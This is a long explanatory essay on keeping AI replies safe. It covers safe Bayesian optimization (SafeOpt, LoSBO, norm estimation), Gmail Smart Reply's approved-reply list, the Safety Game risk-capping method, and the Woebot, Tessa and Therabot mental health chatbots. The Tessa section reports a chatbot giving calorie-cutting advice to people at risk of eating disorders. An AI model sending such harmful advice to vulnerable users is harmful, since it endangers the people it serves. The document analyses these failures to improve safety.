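With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can reach safely. The best setting it can reach safely may not be the best overall. If settings 5 and 6 are painful and setting 8 is ideal, SafeOpt stays below 5, because getting to 8 would require testing a setting it can't certify as safe.

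Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on a catalogue of 1,682 films, which is close to a menu, using ratings from 943 people. The algorithm had to avoid recommending films below a threshold, set at the average rating. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, it next recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from an algorithm without the safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt very rarely broke the rule. But, as with the jokes in Garcelon and colleagues' test, it could estimate which films were similar only because many other people had already rated them.

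### The multiplier β and the norm behind it

All of SafeOpt's safety depends on the lower bounds, and these depend on β. In the original theory, the bounds extend √β standard deviations from the prediction instead of β, with

β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the current round, B limits how rough the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much the data can reveal about it. With t = 20, δ = 0.01 and γ as low as 1, the bounds are at least 363 standard deviations wide on either side. No one can explore with bounds like that, so practitioners set the multiplier to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation that had used valid bounds instead of a shortcut.

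A proposed version of SafeOpt, called Real-β-SafeOpt, uses a newer and much tighter formula in which the multiplier is B plus a term for noise. This multiplier is small enough to use, but calculating it requires a value for B.

B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how rough the function is from the kernel's point of view. Tall peaks and sudden drops both raise it. The technical name is the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a given kernel can build. For the usual kernels, where k(x, x) = 1, it satisfies

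|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ norm × √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

A function has a very large norm if it changes a lot between settings that the kernel treats as nearly identical. If the score changes by 1 between two settings, the norm must be at least 2.2 when the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.9, at least 7.1 at 0.99, and at least 22 at 0.999.

### A million runs for each setting

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the multiplier or the norm is wrong. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a true norm of 10. For each function, they set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so that some inputs were unsafe. They ran every version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with fresh noise each time and 20 tests per run. The permitted chance of a violation, δ, was 1%.

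| Method | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

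Final performance is the score of the setting the algorithm would recommend at the end, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the best possible score is 100%. It stays fairly high even when most runs never start, because the experimenters always placed the starting point on the same safe stretch as the function's highest peak. A harder test would put an unsafe valley between the starting point and that peak.

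The second row is the most worrying. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, but with an assumed norm of 2.5, which is four times too low, more than 13% of runs on the worst function had violations. The rate across all runs on the 100 functions was only 0.859%, which looks compatible with the permitted 1%. A developer has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it's one of the bad ones.

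In the dial example, an overly optimistic model can lead SafeOpt to test a harmful setting. Suppose SafeOpt has classified setting 4 as safe based on setting 3, but the therapist hasn't tested setting 4 yet. The Gaussian process predicts a score of 0.8 there with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the true score is 0.6. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.7, so SafeOpt classifies every setting within one notch of setting 4 as safe, including setting 5. The true score at setting 5 is 0.45, so the next test may hurt the patient. Such errors are more likely to matter with SafeOpt because it deliberately tests the settings where its predictions are most uncertain.

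With the correct norm of 10, the lower bound at setting 4 would be 0.3 or less, and SafeOpt couldn't use that setting to certify others until the therapist had tested it. That prevents the accident, but lower bounds this cautious can also keep a run from starting. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, one measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the tested point. With β = 2, the lower bound there is 0.2 below the prediction. With an assumed norm of 10, it is at least 1.0 below, and with a norm of 20, at least 2.0 below, so the first result has to be far above the threshold before SafeOpt can certify any neighboring setting. Doubling the assumed norm from its true value more than doubled the share of runs that couldn't start.

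A wrong kernel can cause violations even when the norm is right. Fiedler and colleagues tried a kernel that correlated scores over distances four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the functions were much smoother than they were. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the average rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, but either would be far above 1%.

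β = 2 may still be a reasonable choice in some applications. Robotics researchers have used such shortcuts successfully, and if a crash only loses them an afternoon's work, they can adjust β until the crashes stop. A hospital can't do this, because each failed attempt would injure a patient.

### LoSBO: a known slope instead of a known norm

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer turn ordinary prior knowledge into an upper limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) still describes deriving such a limit as impossible "at present". Choosing a very large value to be safe doesn't solve the problem. People have little sense of what counts as large, and a value only twice the true one already stopped two thirds of the runs.

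Their alternative is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. (A function is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some limit.) It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. A setting x′ counts as safe if, for some tested setting x with measured score y,

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L per notch on the way to x′. If L and E are correct, every test is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

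The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test, so a bad prediction can waste a test without making it unsafe. Developers can therefore use the optimistic β = 2 for the search. Suppose the therapist tests setting 4 on the dial and measures 0.62, with E = 0.05. The result certifies only settings up to 4.35, so the therapist still can't test the dangerous setting 5.

This is why LoSBO combines zero violations with the best performance in the table. But the experimenters computed L from the true function, by measuring its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. They also knew how large the noise could be. The zero violations therefore show that the rule works when both numbers are right. If LoSBO assumed a slope of 0.2 per notch but the dial's true slope were 0.5, a setting with a true score of 0.8 could lead it to classify a setting with a true score as low as 0.05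 as safe and test it.

For a machine, an engineer can at least reason about the slope. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, and one team has used the approach to tune a car's steering controller. But *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid slope limit is not trivial in practice. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores poorly in some unusual cases.

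### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep SafeOpt and estimate the norm from the data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random functions that all fit the measurements so far, up to noise. They calculate each function's norm and use a value near the largest as their estimate. The estimate is large when there are few measurements, because the functions differ widely, and it tightens as more measurements make the functions more alike.

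In a test on 200 functions, the new method underestimated the norm twice, well within the 10% its settings allowed. On a function whose true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best setting. On a real pendulum, it improved the controller in 30 tests without a failure.

The guarantee depends on a new assumption, that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation, because nobody can sample from the process by which nature produces functions. The 200 test functions test the assumption only weakly, because a similar random procedure generated them. The successful pendulum run is better evidence, but it involved only one machine.

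Learning roughness from safe data is difficult for a more basic reason. Tokmak and colleagues expect a function to be roughest in the unsafe region, which a safe algorithm avoids. In their example, a system multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a factor a in each step, so it settles down when a = 0.9999 and runs away when a = 1.0001. Their method estimates separate norms for small areas around the tested points, so that a sharp change far away doesn't make the algorithm too cautious everywhere. That helps it explore, but the next test may still lie beyond the data, closer to the sharp change.

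*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains why a finite number of measurements generally gives only an underestimate of a function's RKHS norm. The smoothest curve through the data never has a larger norm than the true function, which may contain a spike between two measurements. The paper's method tracks how the curve's norm grows as measurements become denser, and extrapolates. It has a firmer mathematical basis than earlier estimates, but it requires a sufficiently smooth function and noise-free measurements that are already safe to take. An engineer with a good simulator can meet those conditions, but a pharmacy that learns from its customers can't.

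Wenzel and colleagues say no general solution exists yet, and much recent work still assumes the norm is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) loosens the assumptions about noise but keeps this one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with systems that change over time, also assumes a known limit on the norm.

### How steep is harm in text?

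To use LoSBO on a chatbot's replies, a developer would need a distance between texts and a limit, L, on how much the safety score can change per unit of distance. The simplest distance is the number of characters that differ. Suppose an approved reply recommending 10 mg of a drug has a safety score of 0.9, and the same reply with 100 mg has a score of 0. The two texts differ by one character, so L must be at least 0.9 per character. With a safety threshold of 0.5, LoSBO can then classify a text as safe only if it is within (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9 ≈ 0.44 characters of the approved reply. Every other text differs by at least one character, so LoSBO can send only the approved reply, which makes it equivalent to a fixed menu.

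A developer might instead estimate L from ordinary edits, such as corrected typos and changes of punctuation, which hardly affect harm. If the estimate is 0.01 per character, SafeOpt certifies every text within 40 characters of the approved reply, including the 100 mg version. Measuring distance in words has the same problem, since "You should call an ambulance" and "You should not call an ambulance" are one word apart.

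Language models represent texts as long lists of numbers, and the distances between these lists reflect differences in meaning better than differences in spelling do. Even so, the lists for the two doses may be close together. If the kernel's similarity between them is 0.99, the drop from 0.9 to 0 implies a norm of at least 6.4, and if it is 0.999, a norm of at least 20. A norm of 20 may be workable, but the developer would have to know it in advance, and it depends on the worst pair of similar texts that anyone could write. Finding that pair is much the same problem as finding the harmful replies.

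These representations also have far too many dimensions for the original algorithm, which checks every point on a grid. Fiedler and colleagues call using a grid impractical beyond about three dimensions. They offer a version of LoSBO that doesn't use one, but only for a moderate number of dimensions.

A distance based on wording can also separate responses that give similar advice. It would place "Take one tablet twice a day" far from "Swallow a tablet at breakfast and another at dinner", though the advice is nearly the same. Approval of one would then provide no evidence that the other is safe, and the assistant would lose a harmless and possibly clearer answer.

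A slope limit is more realistic when only a number can change. If the wording is fixed and the dose is a blank to fill in, the distance between two responses is measured in milligrams, and pharmacologists may know how quickly the risk rises. If the safety score falls by at most 0.02 per milligram, approval at 10 mg with a score of 0.9 would cover doses up to 30 mg. The limit would have to hold for the most sensitive patient who might receive the answer, such as someone with kidney failure, or the pharmacy would need separate limits for different groups. It would also no longer apply if the model could change the wording, such as "per day" to "per hour".

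A trained harm classifier could supply the distance. It could place 10 mg and 100 mg far apart, as long as it detected the difference. But any dangerous pair it failed to separate would break the slope limit, so the guarantee would depend on the classifier's accuracy. Conformal policy control does not need a slope limit because it uses measured outcomes to decide how far a model may depart from a safe one.

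LoSBO's other requirement, a limit E on measurement error, is hardly easier to meet. Each customer either comes to harm or doesn't, so if the true chance of harm is 1%, one customer's outcome can differ from it by 0.99, almost the whole scale. Subtracting an E that large would leave no answer above a useful threshold. The pharmacy could pool customers who received the same answer, but it would need about 460, none of them harmed, to be 99% confident that the risk is below 1%. All 460 would have received an answer not yet shown to be safe. A pharmacist's rating would be much less noisy, but a pharmacist would have to read each new answer before it goes out, so the safe set could grow only as fast as the pharmacist can read.

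## Gmail Smart Reply: choosing from a list of approved texts

A list of approved texts can grow much faster if software collects and sorts the candidates and people only check the result. Google built such a list for Smart Reply, a feature that showed three short answers under an incoming email for the user to tap. The feature launched in November 2015 in Inbox, an email app Google ran alongside Gmail, and reached Gmail in 2017. Google has since replaced the system described in *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) with one that generates replies.

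### How a sentence got onto the list

Google's engineers had trained a neural network on about 85 million emails and their replies, and it could write replies freely. But some replies that people often send aren't fit to suggest to someone else. Kannan and colleagues mention "thanks hon!", "your the best!" and "Leave me alone". Banning certain words would stop profanity but not these replies, because each word in them is harmless. The engineers therefore limited the network to a list of approved replies.

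The engineers started with the sentences that users sent most often, a few million in all. A parser reduced each one to its core, so small differences in phrasing mattered less. The engineers then defined 100 meanings by hand, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", to use as labels, with three to five example sentences for each. Software linked sentences that shared words or short phrases and passed the labels along these links. After five passes, it picked 100 sentences that still had no label, treated them as possible new meanings and repeated the process until it found no new meanings.

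Finally, human raters checked the sentences that best matched each meaning. They saw a sentence, the name of its group and a few other sentences from that group, and decided whether the sentence belonged. The sentences were therefore "approved" only in a narrow sense, because a rater could correctly confirm that a sentence meant "thanks" without considering which emails it would suit.

Kannan and colleagues don't give the final length of the list, but in one of their tests a random ranking put the right reply in the top ten 0.0558% of the time, which implies a list of roughly 18,000 replies.

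### Scoring replies against an email

The network scores a reply y to an email x by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the email and the words before it:

P(y|x) = P(y1|x) × P(y2|x, y1) × P(y3|x, y1, y2) × …

The software stores the list as a tree in which every complete path spells out one permitted reply. It builds replies word by word, keeps the most likely beginnings and drops any that aren't on the tree. When it kept 16 beginnings, 93% of the time it found the same best reply as it would have by comparing every reply on the list.

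Smart Reply can suggest only responses that are in the tree. If "Leave me alone" isn't there, Smart Reply can't suggest it, however high its probability.

The tree doesn't stop a permitted reply from appearing under the wrong email. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything, according to Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). The phrase is very common in email, so it was a good guess whenever the network had no strong prediction. It was also one of the meanings the engineers had defined by hand, so restricting the network to a list wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem.

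They solved it by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply was overall. Suppose "I love you" makes up 1% of all replies and "Noon works for me" makes up 0.01%. After a colleague's question about lunch, the network gives "I love you" a probability of 1.2% and "Noon works for me" a probability of 0.5%. "I love you" has the higher probability, but if the software divides each probability by the reply's overall frequency, "Noon works for me" scores 50 and "I love you" scores 1.2.

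Kannan and colleagues also tested the network on emails whose real reply was on the list. It ranked that reply among its top ten 48% of the time, compared with 32% for a ranking by frequency alone. Leaving the real reply out of the top ten isn't always a mistake, because several replies may suit the same email.

The highest-scoring replies were often too similar to be useful together. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", they were nearly all versions of yes. The software showed at most one reply from each group. If the top two included a yes and none of the top three was a no, it searched the negative replies separately and put the best one in third place. The user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". When Google turned these rules off, the click rate fell by about 7.5%.

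### Low coverage with a good fallback

Another neural network controlled whether Smart Reply showed any suggestions. It estimated the probability that the user would answer the email from a phone, based on the email's words and on signals such as whether the user had replied to the sender before. Smart Reply showed suggestions for about 11% of messages.

The network was also supposed to filter out sensitive topics and open-ended questions, but its training data recorded only whether people had replied. Most people reply to an email about a death in the family, so by that measure such an email is well suited to suggested replies.

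Users used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from Inbox on their phones. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) reports a figure of about 12% a year later. The 11% doesn't exactly measure coverage because it is a share of all incoming mail, including newsletters that need no answer. The 10% is closer, but it leaves out suitable suggestions that users ignored and includes any unsuitable ones they sent.

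True coverage was probably still low. Only about a quarter of replies had 20 tokens or fewer, and in a sample of 10 million replies with at most ten tokens, more than 40% occurred only once. Variety in the list helped. On a typical day, Smart Reply made 12,900 different suggestions with 376 different meanings, and users chose 4,115 of those suggestions at least once.

For the pharmacy assistant, 10% coverage would be far too low. If its approved answers were worth 1 and a refusal 0.1, its average helpfulness would be 0.19. Smart Reply could work with such low coverage because users could type their own replies when no suggestion fit. If a typed reply is worth 0.9 because it takes longer, the average is 0.91, slightly better than the 0.9 users would get without suggestions.

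### What clicks leave out

None of these figures measures harm. A click shows that the user found a reply acceptable at that moment, but not whether it hurt the recipient or the sender later regretted it. An ignored suggestion may have been offensive, or the user may have wanted to write more. Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth showing suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one does little harm. That is true if the suggestion only adds clutter, but showing "Sounds good!" under the news of a cancer diagnosis is worse.

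Google continued to judge the feature by clicks. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the scoring network with a much faster one that still chose from a fixed list. An early version favoured long, specific replies, and its click rate was 67% of the original system's. Adding a bonus for common replies changed the answer to "Did you manage to print the document?" from "It's printed" to "Yes, I did", and raised the relative click rate to 88%. Better training brought it to 104%. So the engineers first had to penalise common replies and later had to reward them. In both cases, the click rate did not measure how often a reply was badly wrong.

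Email suggestions were still sometimes poorly chosen. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) collected people's corrections to problematic replies in *I Can't Reply with That* and concluded that the social side of email makes it difficult to suggest good replies. The corrections show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often users see them.

### The user as a second check

Smart Reply's most important safeguard was probably the user, who could edit a suggestion or ignore it. If one suggestion in ten is wrong and users notice 95% of the wrong ones, at most one in 200 leads to a wrong email. The user also has information that the network lacks, such as whether they want to go to a meeting.

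Letting users choose a reply works for email because they know best what they want to say. A customer who asks a pharmacy about wine and stroke medication doesn't know the answer, so being free to ignore a wrong one protects them much less. The suggestions must also differ in meaning. Three ways of saying yes give a hurried user little help in saying no, so Kannan and colleagues made Smart Reply include a negative reply.

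Because users still checked each message before sending it, Google could drop the list without unread text going out. In September 2024 it introduced replies written by Gemini, its language model, for some paying customers. According to Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024), it did so because users sometimes want to say more than "Sounds good to me!", which is a problem of coverage. Google later extended the feature to its Business and Enterprise plans (Google, 2025). In January 2026 it released a free version that imitates the user's style, which Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* presents as an update to Smart Replies.

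Users can still edit these replies before sending them, but Google can no longer be certain of their wording in advance. On its help page, Google warns that Gemini may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information and asks users to report suggestions that feel unsafe.

Some products now make the human check optional too. Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude has been able to send Gmail messages at a user's request. It asks for approval by default, but TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reports that users can let it send without approval, and that administrators control this option on team plans. Google appears more cautious. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes unreleased code for Gemini tasks that would need the user's confirmation before sending anything.

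### The Safety Game

If nobody reads a reply before it is sent, software has to weigh its risk. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes a way to do this for multiple-choice questions, where one possible answer is safe but uninformative. In the paper's example, a user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. The assistant can explain how to make a toxic gas, refuse, or suggest baking soda and vinegar. Nobody has approved these answers, so the method has to keep the bad ones from reaching the user.

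A language model first judges each candidate by answering two yes-or-no questions, one about whether it is helpful and one about whether it is harmful. The score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes". Subtracting the refusal's scores gives each reply i a helpfulness gain, M(i), and an extra risk, Δ(i). Suppose the judgements are as follows:

| Reply | Judged helpful | Judged harmful | Gain M | Extra risk Δ |
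|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Baking soda and vinegar | 49% | 1.65% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Toxic gas | 80% | 55% | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The assistant then chooses a probability π(i) for each reply. It solves a linear program, which means that both the goal and the limits are weighted sums:

maximise Σ π(i) × M(i), subject to Σ π(i) × Δ(i) ≤ T,

where the probabilities add up to 1 and T is the cap on extra risk.

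Nguyen and Tran-Thanh turn this into a game between the assistant and a user who may be harmless or malicious. The assistant picks the probabilities without knowing which. Its opponent picks a penalty rate μ between 0 and β and tries to make the assistant's payoff as small as possible:

Σ π(i) × M(i) − μ × (Σ π(i) × Δ(i) − T).

The opponent's best choice is μ = 0 when the assistant stays below the cap and μ = β when it goes above. If β is large enough that no gain in helpfulness makes up for the penalty, the assistant's best strategy is to stay within the cap.

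With T = 1, the solution gives the baking soda answer with probability 6/7 and the toxic gas answer with probability 1/7, for an average gain of 2.57. The baking soda answer alone would gain 2.5 and stay well below the cap, but the linear program uses the whole risk allowance to gain another 0.07. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that this is typical when the most helpful choice would break the cap. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in limits on average harm.

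Averaging logarithms makes it worse, because it gives too little weight to a rare, large risk. The average probability of harm in this mixture is 1/7 × 55% + 6/7 × 1.65%, or about 9.3%, even though a cap of 1 seems to allow only about 2.7 times the refusal's risk, or 2.7%.

In practice, the software returns the reply with the highest probability instead of picking one at random. Here that reply is baking soda, so nobody gets the toxic gas answer. With T = 2.5, however, the toxic gas answer has a probability of 4/7, so everyone who asks gets it, although its extra risk of 4.0 is far above the cap. This can happen because the cap applies to the random mixture, which the software never uses. A simpler rule would discard every reply whose own extra risk is above T and return the most helpful of the rest, which would be baking soda in both cases.

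Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's default version also replaces the hard cap with a smooth penalty that starts just below T. They acknowledge that this allows slight violations in exchange for more helpfulness. The penalty levels off at β, so a mixture far above the cap receives hardly more penalty than one slightly above it.

### Better choices, unverified risk scores

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared their method with six other ways of ranking the same candidates. They used three benchmarks and five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's best. HHH has 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. They used 662 of its questions, each with ten candidate answers that the models wrote. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety.

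The Safety Game came first or tied for first in 11 of the 15 combinations. On SafetyBench, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B to 54.8%, from 45.7% with the best alternative. For GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest model, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.1%. The smallest model was less accurate with the Safety Game (39.0%) than with the best alternative (44.6%). On HHH, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

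One of the 11 wins is doubtful. The smallest model's winning score on TruthfulQA, 51.4%, matches the score of a version with a linear penalty. With the default smooth penalty, the same model scored 43.7%, below all six alternatives.

The SafetyBench results are good evidence that the method picks the intended option more often, but much weaker evidence about harm. This is because a needlessly cautious answer lowers accuracy as much as a dangerous one, and even the best model chose wrongly on four questions in ten.

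The risk scores come entirely from a language model's probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the model gives a dangerous answer a 1.65% chance of being harmful, the linear program treats it the same as the baking soda answer. In the published prompts, "yes" means that an answer is harmful on HHH but safe on TruthfulQA and SafetyBench. Unless the code reverses the scores for the latter two, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh don't mention, the cap would have limited safety instead of risk on those benchmarks.

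A pharmacy could still use the basic idea on top of its menu. A model would score the risk of each approved answer for the customer's question, which Smart Reply never did, with a handover to a pharmacist as the fallback. The scores would sometimes be wrong, but the worst possible result would be a customer getting the wrong one of the pharmacists' 200 answers. The pharmacists could prepare for that by removing answers like "Yes, that is fine" from the menu.

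## Woebot and Tessa: scripted mental health chatbots and the move to generated text

Smart Reply's users could ignore a bad suggestion before anyone else saw it, but a mental health chatbot sends its replies straight to someone who has asked for help and may be unable to judge them. For years, most developers dealt with this risk by writing every reply in advance. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) cites a review in which 92.5% of mental health chatbots relied entirely on decision trees for their replies. Woebot and Tessa both began this way, and developers later added generated text to both.

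### Staff wrote the lines, software chose among them

Woebot was a cartoonish robot character that took people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Staff writers at Woebot Health, its developer, wrote all of its lines, and clinicians reviewed each one. The writers revised their questions and answers in weekly video sessions, according to CBS News, and programmers coded the revised versions.

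Each conversation followed a decision tree. Woebot asked a question and offered suggested answers, but users could also type their own. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, then picked the next branch. If someone typed "my boss hates me and I'm going to get fired", the classifier might file it under problems at work, and the tree would lead to an exercise on negative thoughts. Woebot couldn't write a new sentence about the boss, which is why Scientific American judged that such bots can't go "totally off the rails".

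This approval was much stronger than that of Google's raters, who only confirmed that a sentence meant "thanks". For clinical programs, Woebot Health also had people rate how closely whole conversations followed established treatment. Because every line had a fixed place in the tree, the clinicians knew which question the user had just answered and approved each line as a reply for that situation. The classifier could still put a user in the wrong situation.

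### Trials of the scripted Woebot

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 70 students with self-reported symptoms of depression and anxiety to two weeks of Woebot or an ebook about depression. At the end, the average depression score on a scale from 0 to 27 was 11.1 with Woebot and 13.7 with the ebook, a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety didn't differ between the groups.

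The trial was small, the students knew which group they were in, and 31% of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. Alison Darcy, one of the paper's three authors, founded the company behind Woebot. The ebook contained no CBT exercises, so the benefit may have come from the exercises rather than the conversation.

Later results were mixed. The 2025 review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as well as clinician-led group therapy, but that trial reported no effect size. Laura Eltahawy and colleagues, who were independent of the company, compared Woebot with a journaling app, basic educational material and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly repeats what users say. Mad in America reports that they found no difference between the four in depression,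 anxiety or mood. The trial may have missed a real difference, but this is a poor result for a product with so much clinical work behind it.

Students in the 2017 trial also reported problems with the script. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked about the worst part of using Woebot, ten mentioned that it failed to understand them or could not handle unexpected answers. Four got stuck in loops, and two found the conversations repetitive.

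### The same chatbot with generated text

In October 2023, Woebot Health began comparing a version of its chatbot that generated replies with the scripted version. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use one or the other for two weeks. This trial is the closest to a direct test of what users lose when a chatbot is limited to a script, although the company ran it and it was too small to detect modest differences.

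The generated version kept much of the old structure. A classifier first checked every message for signs that the user might harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines instead. If another classifier found a message off-topic, the chatbot steered the user back to the exercise. The model's instructions prohibited diagnosis and medical advice, and software checked its output for banned words before the user saw it.

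| | Scripted | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 | 81 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Average bond with the chatbot after two weeks, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems it summarised correctly, according to users | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Average number of sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |

The gap between 69% and 98% is too large to be due to chance, and it is the best evidence that the script made Woebot less helpful. When a user described a problem, the scripted version had to fit it into one of its categories and ask whether it had understood, and it was wrong nearly a third of the time. The generated version could restate the problem without fitting it into a category.

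But part of that gap may come from the classifier rather than the fixed wording. A current language model could probably sort messages into the same categories much more accurately, and the writers could add categories for messages that fit none of them. The trial did not test that combination. The generated version also used a 2022 model, which is now very old.

Being understood more often didn't make people more satisfied. In the scripted group, 34% correctly identified their version, compared with 66% in the generated group, so about two thirds of each group seem to have believed they had the generated version. The trial reports no change in depression or anxiety scores, so it's unclear whether the misunderstandings affected treatment.

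Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. With no failures in that many replies, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 740. But each user received about 27 generated replies, so at a rate of 1 in 740, about one user in 27 would still see a failure within two weeks.

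A reply could also pass these tests and still be bad for the person who got it. When one user said only that they were "hungover", the chatbot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this undesirable but counted it as a pass, though it would be a bad reply to send to someone trying to stop drinking.

The trial can't show which version is safer in a crisis, because it excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year, and both versions used the same classifier to handle dangerous messages. The classifier flagged at least one message from about a fifth of the participants.

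### How Tessa went off its script

Tessa was a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe designing and refining it as a rule-based program. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* explains that Tessa led users through eight ten-minute conversations condensed from an older online course.

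The same team tested the script in a trial of 700 women, published in 2022. Half could use Tessa and half went on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more with Tessa, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. This effect is small, but a cheap program that reaches many people can still be worthwhile. Women in the Tessa group were also more likely to stay free of an eating disorder.

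The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa on its website. In May 2023, shortly before NEDA was due to close its staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, to lose one to two pounds a week. Many diet leaflets contain the same advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot down within days.

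Kate Wells reported for NPR in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran the software, had upgraded it in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the trial, said that her team had designed a closed system that couldn't produce such advice. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the association about it and that the association would have refused.

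The new feature is the most likely source of the diet advice, because eating disorder specialists are unlikely to have written it into the script. But no public technical analysis seems to have traced the advice to that feature, and some authors doubt that Tessa was ever purely scripted. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* points out that Tessa also contained a "proprietary AI algorithm". As evidence, it cites Tessa's reply of "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who had written that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements.

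That reply is weak evidence of generated text. It looks like a line someone wrote for users who had just listed their strengths, and a simple script would send it whatever the user typed. The diet advice and the misplaced praise are probably different failures. The diet advice was text that no specialist had approved, while the praise was an approved line sent to the wrong person.

A menu of approved responses could have prevented the first failure, but only if Tessa was still restricted to it. NEDA seems to have believed that Tessa had a fixed script long after the software could go beyond it. A separate program could have compared each outgoing message with the approved lines and blocked anything else. This check is simple when all the responses are scripted, and it would have revealed the change the first time Tessa generated a message outside the script.

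### Therabot: generated replies with staff reading along

Nicholas Jacobson, who co-wrote the Tessa paper, went on to develop Therabot, a chatbot that generates its replies, at Dartmouth College. He told a meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that his team had first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, which led to unsafe or ineffective replies. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the team then had experts write the training conversations by hand. Therabot learned from these conversations, but nobody approved the replies it sent.

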